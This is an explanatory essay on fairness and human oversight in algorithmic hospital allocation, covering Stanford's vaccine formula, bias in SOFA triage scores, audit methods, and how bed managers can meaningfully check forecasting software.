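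The formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, based on factors such as age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and state guidelines, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). Most residents lost points because of their age. They also got no points for location because they had no assigned unit, according to an email that Palo Alto Online obtained. The head of pediatrics wrote that most residents would have been among the first 10,000 people, but leaders had not realized that almost none would be among the first 5,000. They could have learned this by counting the residents among the first 5,000 before releasing the list.

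The chief residents said that leaders learned of the error on Tuesday, December 15, three days before vaccinations began, and did nothing. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to say whether leaders had known. He said that lists meant for review had gone out as final, and that the hospital began correcting them on Thursday morning. More than 200 residents and fellows protested on Friday. By Monday night, more than 600 had received a vaccine, and department heads had replaced the formula in deciding who faced the greatest risk. The residents noticed the problem quickly, but only the leaders had the authority to change the list.

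Correcting the points for location would not have settled every dispute. Sehgal explained that giving more weight to the danger of severe illness, or to hard-hit communities, ranks young staff lower, while giving more weight to direct care of COVID-19 patients ranks other people lower. UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco prioritized the employees with the most patient contact, including janitors, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*.

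Stanford's residents could discover the pattern within days because they worked together and could compare who had an appointment. The people Hospital B sent home are unlikely to meet, and none of them knows that Hospital A would have admitted them. So a planner can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that her allocation is fair.

### Fairness to the staff who fill the gap

When a shift has too few nurses, the hospital has to call someone in. Hu and colleagues, who ran the staffing pilot at Hackensack, warn that nurses may feel unfairly treated if the hospital keeps calling the same people, and that frequent calls at short notice can cause stress. They recommend sharing both the calls and the extra pay fairly. These two aims can conflict, because a nurse with small children may find a call a burden, while a nurse without them may welcome the chance to earn more.

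Suppose a manager has 30 nurses and 40 extra shifts to fill over a winter. If she always calls the ten nurses most likely to say yes, each of them works four extra shifts and the other 20 never get the extra pay. Software trained to predict who will accept a shift would pick the same ten. She could offer shifts in rotation, so that everyone has a chance at the extra pay, and limit how many each nurse may work. Filling a shift would then take more calls, which is a real drawback when she has only a few hours.

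Nurses are also harmed when a forecast is too low. If a department expects 80 patients and plans for four per nurse, it schedules 20 nurses. If 100 patients come, each nurse has five. When the forecast is too high, the hospital pays for idle time, unless it sends nurses home unpaid and passes the cost on to them. When a hospital weighs the harm of having one nurse too few against the harm of having one too many, it should therefore count harm to staff as well as to patients. It should also check forecast errors by shift, because if the model often misses rises in patient numbers at night, the same night staff get the extra work each time.

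Moving nurses between wards raises similar problems. Varghese notes that staff may resist leaving familiar units at short notice, and recommends cross-training and asking frontline staff for feedback. At Stanford, a member of the residents' training community wrote that the hospital was recruiting residents for its COVID-19 intensive-care surge unit the same week it left them off the vaccine list. A hospital could avoid this by deciding on extra duties and protective supplies together.

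### How to audit an allocation

An audit should begin with the quantity the model predicts. Auditors can check whether two patients, or two hospitals, with the same need could have different recorded values. If so, they can train a second model on another measure of need and see who would gain or lose, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared predictions of cost with predictions of illness. For a bed forecast, they might compare the number of patients admitted with the number doctors wanted to admit, including those sent home or transferred because no bed was free.

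The auditors should then break down the forecast errors by site, shift and patient group, and record whether each forecast was too high or too low. If a forecast is five beds too high at Hospital A and five too low at Hospital B, the regional total is still right. For small groups, the auditors may have to combine several months of data to rule out chance.

A forecast can match the records exactly and still leave need unmet, so the auditors also need evidence that doesn't depend on how many beds each hospital received. At Hospital B, they could look at the share of tests that were positive, how sick patients were on admission, and how many people came back after staff sent them home. If Hospital B admits much sicker patients than Hospital A does, it is probably turning away people whom Hospital A would admit.

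Another check is to compare need among places that received the same amount. *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments* did this for the extra payments hospitals receive from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Although the counties with the largest proportions of Black residents received more per resident ($9, compared with $4 elsewhere), they had about 76 more premature deaths per 100,000 residents than other counties with equal payments. Hospital funding is only one influence on early deaths, so the comparison shows unequal need but not how many deaths more money would prevent.

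Auditors should be wary of the records they use to identify disadvantaged patients. US hospitals can enter Z codes for social risks, such as homelessness. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that staff entered them for 2.8% of patients with simpler conditions but only 1.5% of those with complex ones, although several chronic illnesses together are linked to greater social risk. Patients who had more contact with the health system had more codes. An audit that relied on Z codes would miss many of the people who have the most trouble getting care.

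Patients and staff can describe problems that do not appear in the records. Chin recommends including patients when developers design an algorithm, and asking patients, clinicians and administrators about fairness once it is in use. At Stanford, an internal medicine resident said that residents, senior physicians and department chairs had no part in the decisions about vaccines. The hospital later agreed to include the chief residents in committee meetings. If it had shown them a draft list, they could have noticed the missing names before vaccination began.

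Hospitals need to check the final allocation as well as the model's output, because managers may override the model more often for some groups than for others. Varghese advises hospitals to break down waiting times, discharges and transfer approvals by geography, insurance, language and race. If auditors find that Hospital B's transfer requests fail twice as often as Hospital A's, someone with authority over transfers must be responsible for finding out why.

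*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026) found that 18 of 23 studies discussed equity in some form, but few formally evaluated whether the software worked equally well for different groups. It also warns that a model can be equally accurate for everyone and still increase inequality if only well-funded academic hospitals have it.

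In a surge, a hospital with a good forecast may hire the region's spare nurses several days before its neighbors know they need them. A shared system could reduce this advantage. Varghese reports that a command center linking city and rural hospitals in New South Wales, Australia, cut transfer times for rural patients by 18%, but does not treat such figures as proof of what caused the improvement. An audit of only the hospitals with the software could not detect harm to those without it.

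## Should a score help decide which patient gets scarce treatment?

Even if a planner shares out ventilators fairly between hospitals, a hospital with too few still has to choose which patients get one. US states have written crisis standards of care for this situation, and most rank patients by a score of how badly their organs are failing. Researchers have proposed replacing that score with a model trained on patients' records.

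### When crisis standards begin, and who applies them

Hospitals should start ranking patients only when demand has overwhelmed intensive care despite every effort to expand it, according to most of the guidance reviewed in *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak*. States have their own procedures for declaring that this point has been reached. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, a review of state plans, describes Colorado's ten-step procedure, which includes local triggers for requesting a disaster declaration from the governor.

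Arizona and New Mexico formally activated crisis standards in 2020, according to ASTHO's *Scarce Medical Resources Caused by COVID-19 Lead to Difficult Allocation Decisions*. Northern Idaho activated them in September 2021, and the rest of Idaho did so ten days later. Idaho ended the measures by December but reactivated them in the south during the next surge (Western Today's *Crisis standards activated for southern Idaho health systems*). Alaska activated its standards for 20 facilities on October 2, 2021, according to the state's announcement, *Alaska activates the State's Crisis Standards of Care* (2021). New Mexico activated its standards again that month (Network for Public Health Law, 2022).

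Activating crisis standards of care allows a hospital to ration treatment but doesn't mean that it will rank patients. Fortune (2021) reported that Idaho's hospitals could give intensive-care rooms to the patients most likely to survive, but could also put beds in classrooms and conference rooms. Few hospitals have used scores to ration treatment, so researchers mostly study the scores by simulating rationing with records of patients who did get treatment.

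The reviewed guidance often has patients ranked by a triage officer who has no direct contact with them, or by a team, so that no one person bears the burden. A treating doctor is supposed to do her best for her own patient, while triage aims to save as many people as possible, so one person can't easily do both. A recommended team has a senior intensive-care physician, another intensive-care professional and someone from outside the unit. But without direct contact, the team may know little about a patient beyond the record.

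Under some plans, families and clinicians can appeal, and a review board may oversee the process. A team can quickly settle an appeal about a wrong laboratory result. An appeal against the rule itself is much harder to settle during a surge, because changing the rule for one patient would change the ranking of others.

### What the SOFA score can and cannot predict

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24. Higher scores mean worse organ failure. The inputs are blood oxygen, blood pressure, consciousness, and blood tests of kidney function, liver function and clotting. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared three protocols that turn the score into priority bands.

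| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | None | 15 or more |

In a severe shortage, only patients in the first band get treatment. A patient with a score of 7 would therefore qualify in New York but not in Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania and Maryland protocols also lower the priority of patients with serious chronic illnesses.

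The bands separate groups of patients fairly well. Among White patients in the study, 3.8% of those in Pennsylvania's first band died, compared with 50.1% in the fourth. But about half of those in this lowest band survived with treatment, and the score could not identify which ones would.

Doctors developed SOFA to monitor intensive-care patients with sepsis, and it describes how their organs are working now. It leaves out age, the cause of the illness and whether the damage is reversible. COVID-19 often caused severe failure of the lungs alone, and a patient with no other organ failure scores at most 4. That score puts the patient in the first band of all three protocols, however poor their chances of survival are.

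In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) tested SOFA on 7,660 patients who needed life support, chosen so that 90% had COVID-19. In the ten hospitals they used for validation, SOFA had an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and New York's SOFA bands had 0.51. Adding age raised the AUROC to 0.62. The abstract gives 0.66, which matches the result from the hospitals where they developed the new score. SOFA predicted that 13% of patients under 40 and 14% of those over 80 would die, but 5% and 31% did.

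A new score adds 0.26 points to a patient's SOFA score for each year of age above 18. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 9 gets 12.1, and a 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 gets 17.5. The younger patient would have priority under this score, while New York's SOFA bands would put the older one first.

Whether age or SOFA score is the better predictor can depend on the patient group. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* found an AUROC of 0.80 for age and 0.68 for SOFA in COVID-19 patients. In intensive-care patients without COVID-19, the AUROC was 0.63 for age and 0.74 for SOFA.

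New York's guideline also uses SOFA to decide whether a patient keeps a ventilator after a trial period. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City’s Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, applied it to 674 patients from one hospital system in the spring 2020 surge. Over 15 days, about 164 of them would have been denied a ventilator or had one withdrawn. Of those patients, 44.4% actually survived, compared with 34.8% of the new patients who would have received the withdrawn ventilators. The difference could be due to chance (P = .06), but a rule meant to save lives should produce a clear difference in the opposite direction. Many of the patients who would have lost ventilators had been on them for at least a week, and their scores had not improved enough. About 61% of that group survived, so the rule seems to treat slow recovery as failure.

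### How the score affects Black patients

Miller and colleagues studied 95,549 patients treated in 2014 and 2015. Nearly equal shares of Black and White patients fell into Pennsylvania's first band (66.9% and 68.0%), so an audit of those shares alone would reveal little wrong. But 2.7% of the Black patients in that band died, compared with 3.8% of the White patients. SOFA had overestimated Black patients' risk of death relative to that of White patients.

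To measure the effect on priority, the researchers raised the cutoff for Black patients by two points, the amount needed for eligible Black patients to have the same adjusted odds of death as eligible White patients. By that standard, in a severe shortage, Pennsylvania's rule would wrongly exclude Black patients in 15.6% of their hospital stays, New York's in 9.0% and Maryland's in 6.5%.

These figures may overstate the unfairness. Before adjustment, Black patients clearly survived more often than White patients only at scores of 0 to 3 and 5. Raising the cutoff only for Black patients would give those with a score of 6 or 7 higher priority in Pennsylvania, but their prospects were not clearly better than those of White patients with the same score.

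*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the SOFA score would wrongly deny first priority to 9.4% of Black patients. Leaving out creatinine, a measure of kidney function, reduced the error. Black patients tend to have higher creatinine than White patients with equally healthy kidneys, so the test can add points for kidney failure they don't have. Colorado modified its score in 2021 to address this.

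Racial differences in SOFA scores vary between populations. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, a study of 2,320 patients in Connecticut, found that Black patients were more likely than White patients to score 6 or higher. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) found that in Rochester, New York, White patients had slightly higher scores than Black patients when they went on ventilators. A hospital would have to check the score on its own patients.

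Researchers have since updated SOFA using data from 1,319 intensive-care units. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found that the new version had similar calibration across recorded racial groups. Its largest error, which a check of those groups alone would have missed, was to underestimate deaths among the 14.3% of patients whose race was unknown. Those patients died at nearly twice the overall rate.

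### Disability complaints and what changed

Alabama's 2010 plan listed people with severe intellectual disability or advanced dementia as examples of those who "may be poor candidates for ventilator support". In March 2020 the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program filed a complaint that the plan violated three federal laws, according to *Discrimination and Bias in State Triage Protocols Toward Populations With Intellectual Disabilities*. Washington State drew protests for recommending only palliative care for patients with a "loss of reserves" in areas including physical ability and cognition. *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts* cites a review which found that 11 of 26 states' ventilator guidelines recommended excluding some adults.

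The federal Office for Civil Rights responded that hospitals should not deny care on the basis of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life, or judgements of a person's worth based on disability or age. States revised their protocols in the spring and summer of 2020, and many removed age. Hermsen and colleagues want to restore age because including it would save more lives and reduce the score's racial error. Researchers can use more data to estimate how many lives are at stake, but not to determine whether saving them justifies ranking people by age.

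One way to avoid discrimination is to consider only conditions that affect survival. *PREparedness, REsponse and SySTemic transformation (PRE-RE-SyST)* gives the example of Down's syndrome. Some people with it have heart disease that makes them less likely to survive COVID-19, but the syndrome itself is no reason to lower anyone's priority. Even the SOFA score can penalize a disability, since its measure of consciousness includes speech. A patient who has never spoken may get points for brain dysfunction unless someone corrects the score.

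Some people who use ventilators at home also feared that a hospital would take theirs. *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation* quotes Alice Wong, a disability activist, who imagined a doctor giving her ventilator to someone with "a better shot at survival". This fear could keep people from seeking treatment.

### The case for a learned score

The argument for replacing SOFA with a learned score has four premises:

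1. Triage should save as many lives as possible.
2. Better predictions of survival help to do that.
3. A learned model predicts survival better than the existing scores.
4. Staff can correct the model's errors.

Not everyone accepts that saving the most lives should be the only aim. A patient with a 45% chance of survival could reasonably object to losing all chance of a ventilator to someone with a 50% chance. Supporters of that aim reply that counting lives treats each person's survival as equally important, and that ignoring large differences would lead to many deaths. Both points are reasonable, and together they favor grouping patients into broad bands of predicted survival over ranking them by small differences. The case for using the prediction is much stronger when one patient has a 90% chance and another has 10%.

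Better predictions of survival don't always save more lives, because the number saved depends on how much treatment improves each patient's chances. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of survival with an intensive-care bed and 60% without, while another has 60% with a bed and 5% without. A survival score puts the first patient ahead, although the bed would raise the second patient's chances by almost twice as much. Defenders of survival scores can reply that patients who need a ventilator will nearly always die without one, so survival with treatment is a good measure of benefit. This argument is more convincing for ventilators than for beds or drugs.

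The length of treatment matters too. In the New York surge, a quarter of patients needed a ventilator for five days or less and a quarter for 25 days or more. A ventilator used by one patient for 25 days could instead have been used by five patients for five days each. A model could also predict how long a patient will need treatment, but *Valuing lives*, an analysis of US disability law, warns that ranking people by how long they need care may discriminate against those who need longer because of a disability.

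There is good evidence that a learned model would predict better for familiar diseases, but the evidence is weaker for new ones. Age predicted outcomes better than SOFA for COVID-19 and worse for other illnesses, and nobody could have learned which was better for COVID-19 until enough patients had recovered or died. Recorded deaths also partly reflect doctors' decisions to stop treatment. If doctors stopped sooner for some groups, a model would predict poor outcomes for those patients. Still, a learned score only has to predict better than the existing one, and New York's bands did little better than chance in the Midwestern hospitals. A hospital could keep a simple score at first and switch when a learned one proves more accurate on current patients.

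Staff are best placed to correct errors in the inputs. Protocols usually treat missing measurements as normal, which makes a patient look healthier. In the New York simulation, 30.7% of the patients who had the highest priority when they went on a ventilator were missing at least three of their six organ scores. Only 20% of those with missing scores survived, compared with 40% of the whole group. A triage officer who noticed the missing scores could order the tests before ranking anyone.

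The officer is much less able to correct the prediction itself. She doesn't examine the patient, may defer to the number, and can't tell from one case that the model is wrong about a whole group. She also gets no feedback from refusals, because a patient who dies without a ventilator seems to confirm a prediction that he would have died with one. On appeal, the treating doctor can add what he knows, such as that the patient began to improve an hour ago. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest as a general claim, although it holds for wrong or missing data.

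### Lotteries, reserves and other alternatives

Herington and colleagues tested several rules on 3,707 hospital admissions in Rochester, assuming there was one ventilator for every two patients and that anyone without a ventilator would die. The simulation paired patients at random and gave the ventilator to whichever patient had priority.

| Rule | Survivors per 1,000 patients | Black patients who got a ventilator | White patients who got a ventilator |
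|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 363 | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Maryland | 371 | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| New York | 376 | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| SOFA without bands | 380 | 51.8% | 49.7% |
| Colorado (includes age) | 389 | 56.5% | 47.8% |
| Youngest age band first | 392 | 59.8% | 46.6% |

Choosing patients with perfect knowledge of who would survive would have saved about 462 lives per thousand, roughly 99 more than a lottery. The best rule saved 29 more than the lottery, and New York's saved 13 more. New York's rule was itself mostly a lottery. About 86% of the patients fell into its first band, so in roughly three-quarters of the pairs both patients had the same priority and the choice between them was random.

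A lottery gives everyone an equal chance and needs no prediction, but it can give the last ventilator to someone with almost no hope of recovery. *Lottery or Triage?* reports that prominent guidance from early in the pandemic recommended a compromise in which only patients with similar prospects enter a lottery. The weak performance of the scores supports treating patients within a wide range of scores as similar.

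First come, first served is also simple, and hospitals normally work that way. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating crisis triage* that in a crisis it favors people who live nearby, have transport, and know when to seek help. Their simulation compares it with a lottery and six other strategies, but they have not yet published the results.

Doctors using their own judgement can consider things a score omits, such as how quickly a patient is getting worse. But two doctors may rank the same patients differently, and their views of a disabled person's quality of life may affect their rankings without anyone noticing. Simulations can't easily test their judgement, because records of patients who all got ventilators don't show whom the doctors would have refused.

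A reserve system sets aside part of the supply for a group, such as people from disadvantaged neighborhoods, and ranks patients only within each category. Miller and colleagues note that even a perfectly calibrated score does not account for some communities' greater need for intensive care, which a reserve can address. Organ donation programs have used such systems.

The number of patients treated from a group with reserved places can depend on whether the hospital fills those places first or last. Suppose a hospital reserves three of its ten ventilators for a group that includes two of the seven highest-ranked patients and three of the top ten. If it fills the reserved places first, the top ten patients get the ventilators, as they would without a reserve, and three of them are from the group. If it fills the seven open places first, two patients from the group get open places and three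 more get the reserved ones, for a total of five. A hospital that announces a 30% reserve should therefore also say which places it fills first.

### Tests of learned and language-model triage

The following tests used past records or simulated cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (2023), Li, Mao and colleagues trained a model to assign ventilators each day in a simulated hospital. The model gained a point for each patient who went home alive and lost one for each who died. It also lost points if the racial mix of patients on ventilators differed from that of all patients who needed one. More patients survived than under the existing rules, and only a lottery shared the ventilators more evenly between racial groups. But the developers had to decide how much weight to give an uneven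 distribution relative to a death, a moral judgement that can't be made through training.

Researchers have mostly tested language models on an easier task, sorting emergency patients by urgency. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that the models did substantially better than older machine-learning methods. However, they tended to underuse the most urgent level, and many favored some demographic groups over others. In a shortage, underusing that level could delay care for the sickest patients even if the model were right about most others.

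Choosing a larger or medically trained model may not reduce bias. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) found that neither choice guaranteed less bias. In most of the analyses, the most consistent model was a fairly small one that the researchers had trained further.

Two other projects from August 2026 examine how people might use such models. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) compares a single model, which allocates simulated hospital beds and checks its own decisions, with a team of nine models, two of which only audit. It also varies how many decisions the auditors can review, since an auditor that can review too few could create a false sense of safety. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) measures how a model's probabilities change during a conversation after it has made a recommendation. If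 they change when the medical facts have not, two triage officers could get different advice about the same patient because one asked a follow-up question.

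## What makes human oversight more than a formality?

A hospital's bed manager is often better placed than a triage officer to correct a model's advice, because she can phone the wards and will know by morning how many beds patients needed. Whether she improves on the advice depends on her authority to refuse it, the time she has to think, her knowledge of things the model doesn't take into account, her skill in judging its output, and her means of carrying out her decision.

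### Five conditions on a night shift

Suppose a bed manager starts a night shift during an influenza surge. The software recommends opening four extra beds, but she thinks patients will need six.

She has the authority to refuse if she can open six beds herself. If she has to wake an executive to depart from the recommendation, but not to follow it, she will probably call only when she is nearly certain the recommendation is wrong. The hospital could instead let her open up to three beds more or fewer than the software recommends without asking anyone.

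Staff have the least time to check a model's prediction when the decision matters most. With a queue of patients and two phones ringing, the person placing patients may have a minute to consider it. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical software, cites a study in which recommendations influenced clinicians' treatment decisions even when the advice was poor, and more so when the clinicians were under mental strain. Having a colleague take calls for ten minutes at the start of the shift would give the person placing patients time to check the prediction.

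If a nursing home rang at 6:30 to say that eight residents had fallen ill, the night manager has information the model doesn't have. She has fewer such sources than a day manager, because many of the people who know tomorrow's discharge plans have gone home. The day manager therefore has to pass on what she has heard, because the night manager's figure of six is a guess if she has only the software's screen to go by.

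To judge the forecast, the manager needs to know what data it uses and when it has been wrong before, such as on Sunday nights. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions. This is a serious problem if the manager has to judge the whole forecast, but less so if she only has to notice that the patient count is out of date or that the forecast can't include the nursing home.

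Finally, she needs enough nurses to carry out her decisions. Hackensack's leaders could not find enough on 28 of 69 days, and a decision to open six beds achieves little if there are nurses for only four. The hospital can help by giving her an on-call list and the power to offer extra pay without approval.

Under the policies on "meaningful" oversight that Green reviewed, overseers should have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. A hospital could meet all these conditions and still leave its night manager without the time to assess the model's advice or the nurses to carry out a different plan.

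### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to reduce anchoring is to have the manager write down her own number before she sees the software's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the software's answers from the start, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first.

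Radiologists who decided before seeing the software's answers agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their own answers afterwards. They took no longer, but they found the software less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The software was more accurate than the radiologists, yet seeing its answers from the start improved their accuracy only slightly, because they also followed its mistakes.

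Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that interrupt automatic acceptance of advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an online experiment in which 199 people chose which ingredient they would replace to cut a meal's carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its advice and an explanation, while others used forcing designs, such as one that made them wait for the advice. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient.

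| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the advice was wrong, although people with no advice did better still. Overall, it made almost no difference to accuracy. Judging by these results, forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the advice was right, which nearly canceled the 19-point gain when it was wrong. If that loss is real, forcing helps only when more than about a fifth of recommendations are wrong. A hospital would then benefit most from requiring first estimates during a surge or after the disease changes, when the model is least reliable.

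*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, also found that deciding first helped mainly when the recommendation was wrong. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who tended to enjoy demanding thought less.

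In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a diagnosis first agreed with the AI more closely than those who used it throughout, the opposite of what happened with the radiologists. The comparison covered only 11 physicians, and accuracy rose by similar amounts in both groups. Judging from these studies, making a decision before consulting software seems to affect how often people agree with it more than how often they are right.

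### What to show and what to ask

A manager who is told only to "open four beds" has nothing to check. If the screen also showed a one-in-five chance of needing more than six, based on 14 patients waiting at 6:40 p.m., she could check in a few seconds whether 14 patients were actually waiting. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. Checking a patient count takes less effort than working out how many beds to open, but checking a chart of 40 weighted inputs probably doesn't.

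The best evidence for showing uncertainty is the trial in which physicians scored higher when they also saw ratings of the advice's likely accuracy. Bradford's experience supports showing the age of the data. Command-center staff there learned to check several systems because the records on their screens were often out of date. A time stamp would make some of that checking unnecessary. The software could also withhold its recommendation when the data are more than a few hours old.

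The hospital can ask the manager for a reason both when she follows the software and when she overrides it, so that following it doesn't become the easy option. "Matches my own estimate" and "no other information" are both acceptable reasons for following it, but they mean different things to someone reading the record later. There is little evidence on this measure, and Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. A short menu with one line for details would probably work better than a long form, which tired staff may fill in by copying yesterday's answer.

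### Preparing before the surge

Leaders can settle some questions before a surge so the manager doesn't have to settle them at night. Parker and colleagues report that the Johns Hopkins hospitals had no set criteria for moving between their six surge levels and made those decisions in real time. If leaders agree in October that a missing bed is three times as bad as an idle one, the manager should add beds until the chance of running short is no more than 25%. She can then spend her ten minutes judging whether tonight's forecast is right. She should still be able to refuse when the forecast crosses the threshold, since otherwise she would have to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong.

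In a silent trial, such as the one at Mount Sinai, the software makes forecasts that nobody acts on. This lets a hospital measure the errors on its own patients without risk. But it delays any benefit, and a trial run during a mild winter gives little information about how the software would perform in a surge. A silent trial also can't show how managers will react to the advice. Green recommends testing people and the algorithm together before adoption, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners.

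After adoption, somebody has to notice when the forecasts get worse. Qian and colleagues discuss the need to monitor a system like CPAS while it is in use. A simple drift alarm counts how often demand falls outside the 90% prediction interval. If the forecast is well calibrated and its misses are independent, it will miss on three or more nights in 2.6% of weeks, and on four or more in 0.3%. Over a 20-week season, such a forecast still has about a 41% chance of at least one week with three or more misses, compared with 5% for four or more.

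A hospital could have an analyst investigate after three misses, and it could switch off the recommendations after four. It would need a fallback, such as a six-week average, and a named person on call with the authority to switch to it. Without a rule agreed in advance, the decision would fall to the busiest staff.

Drills without the model keep that fallback usable. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that people may lose skills they stop practicing, and computers also fail for ordinary reasons. Once a month, the manager could plan a past night by hand and compare her plan with what happened. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes simulations that include deliberately wrong recommendations, so that clinicians practice catching them. This is safer than planting errors on a real shift, but it is still only a proposal. Green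 notes that training reduces but does not eliminate automation bias, and the physicians in the Pakistan trial had also been trained.

These steps take time and annoy people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which stricter forcing improved decisions but made systems less pleasant to use. Participants in *To Trust or to Think* rated the forcing designs more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. If giving a first estimate and a reason takes three minutes, that is reasonable for one nightly decision about how many beds to open. But requiring both for each of 30 patient placements would take an hour and a half, and staff would soon click through them. A hospital should save these steps for the few decisions where a mistake would be serious and the manager may know something useful.

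### Four weeks of decisions

Suppose the manager keeps a record for 28 nights. Each evening she writes down her own estimate before seeing the software's recommendation, then records her decision and the reason for it. In the morning, someone else enters how many extra beds patients needed, counting both the patients who got a bed and those who waited in the emergency department. She follows the recommendation on 19 nights and overrides it on nine. The table shows those nine nights, plus two on which she followed the recommendation and the screen showed that the data were old.

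| Night | Own estimate | Recommended | Opened | Needed | Reason she gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | Outbreak at a nursing home |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | Department feels full |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Agree with forecast (data nine hours old) |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 | Nearby hospital is diverting ambulances |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 | Department feels full |
| 13 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | No more nurses available |
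| 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | Nursing home taking back two patients |
| 19 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | Department feels full |
| 20 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | No more nurses available |
| 22 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 | Ice has stopped two patients going home |
| 24 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Agree with forecast (data 11 hours old) |

She departed from the recommendation on 32% of nights. The hospital can check whether that helped by comparing the number of beds she opened with the number the software recommended. The next table groups the nights by reason and weights a missing bed three times as heavily as an idle one.

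| Reason | Nights | Cost if she had followed | Cost of her decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the software | 19 | 36 | 36 |
| Specific news | 4 | 23 | 4 |
| Department feels full | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| No more nurses available | 2 | 1 | 12 |

On the four nights when she had specific news, her decisions cut the cost from 23 to 4. When the department merely felt full, they raised it from 4 to 6, probably because the forecast already included the patients she could see. The two nights without enough nurses reflect a staffing problem, as at Hackensack, rather than her judgement. Without those nights, the total cost was 46 with her decisions, and would have been 63 if she had always followed the software.

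We can look for rubber-stamping on the nights when she followed the software. Suppose her own estimate differed from the recommendation by at least two beds on seven of those 19 nights, and she switched to the software's number each time. The software was closer to the truth on five of them, so switching was usually wise. Her own number was closer on nights 8 and 24, when the age of the data gave her a good reason to keep it. She missed both faults she could have seen, and those two nights account for five missing beds.

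The override rate would not have shown any of this. A colleague who also overrode the model on nine nights, always because the department felt full, would have the same 32% rate. If her overrides did as badly on average, they would raise the cost by 6. For a manager who never overrode the model, the hospital could check the nights with visible faults to see whether she was reading the screen.

Four weeks is a short time to judge anyone, and nearly half the gain from specific news came from night 9 alone, so the hospital should combine several months of records before changing a rule. It should use the record to improve the system before using it to assess the manager, because fear of blame may otherwise stop her from overriding or lead her to write safer reasons. Based on this record, the most useful changes would be a feed of ambulance diversions and a larger on-call list.

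### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws, one of which is that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. Most of the evidence suggests they can't. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention.

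The second flaw follows from the first. If a policy allows a poor algorithm as long as a person checks it, and the check doesn't work, the policy makes the algorithm look safe without making it safe. It also lets officials and vendors promote a tool as better than human judgement and, when it fails, blame the person who was supposed to check it. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, for example, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

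A hospital could do the same. Its executives might buy a forecast that misses most sudden rises and announce that a manager always makes the final decision. If a ward then ran short, investigators would ask why the manager accepted the forecast, but they might not ask who bought it or who left her with nobody to call.

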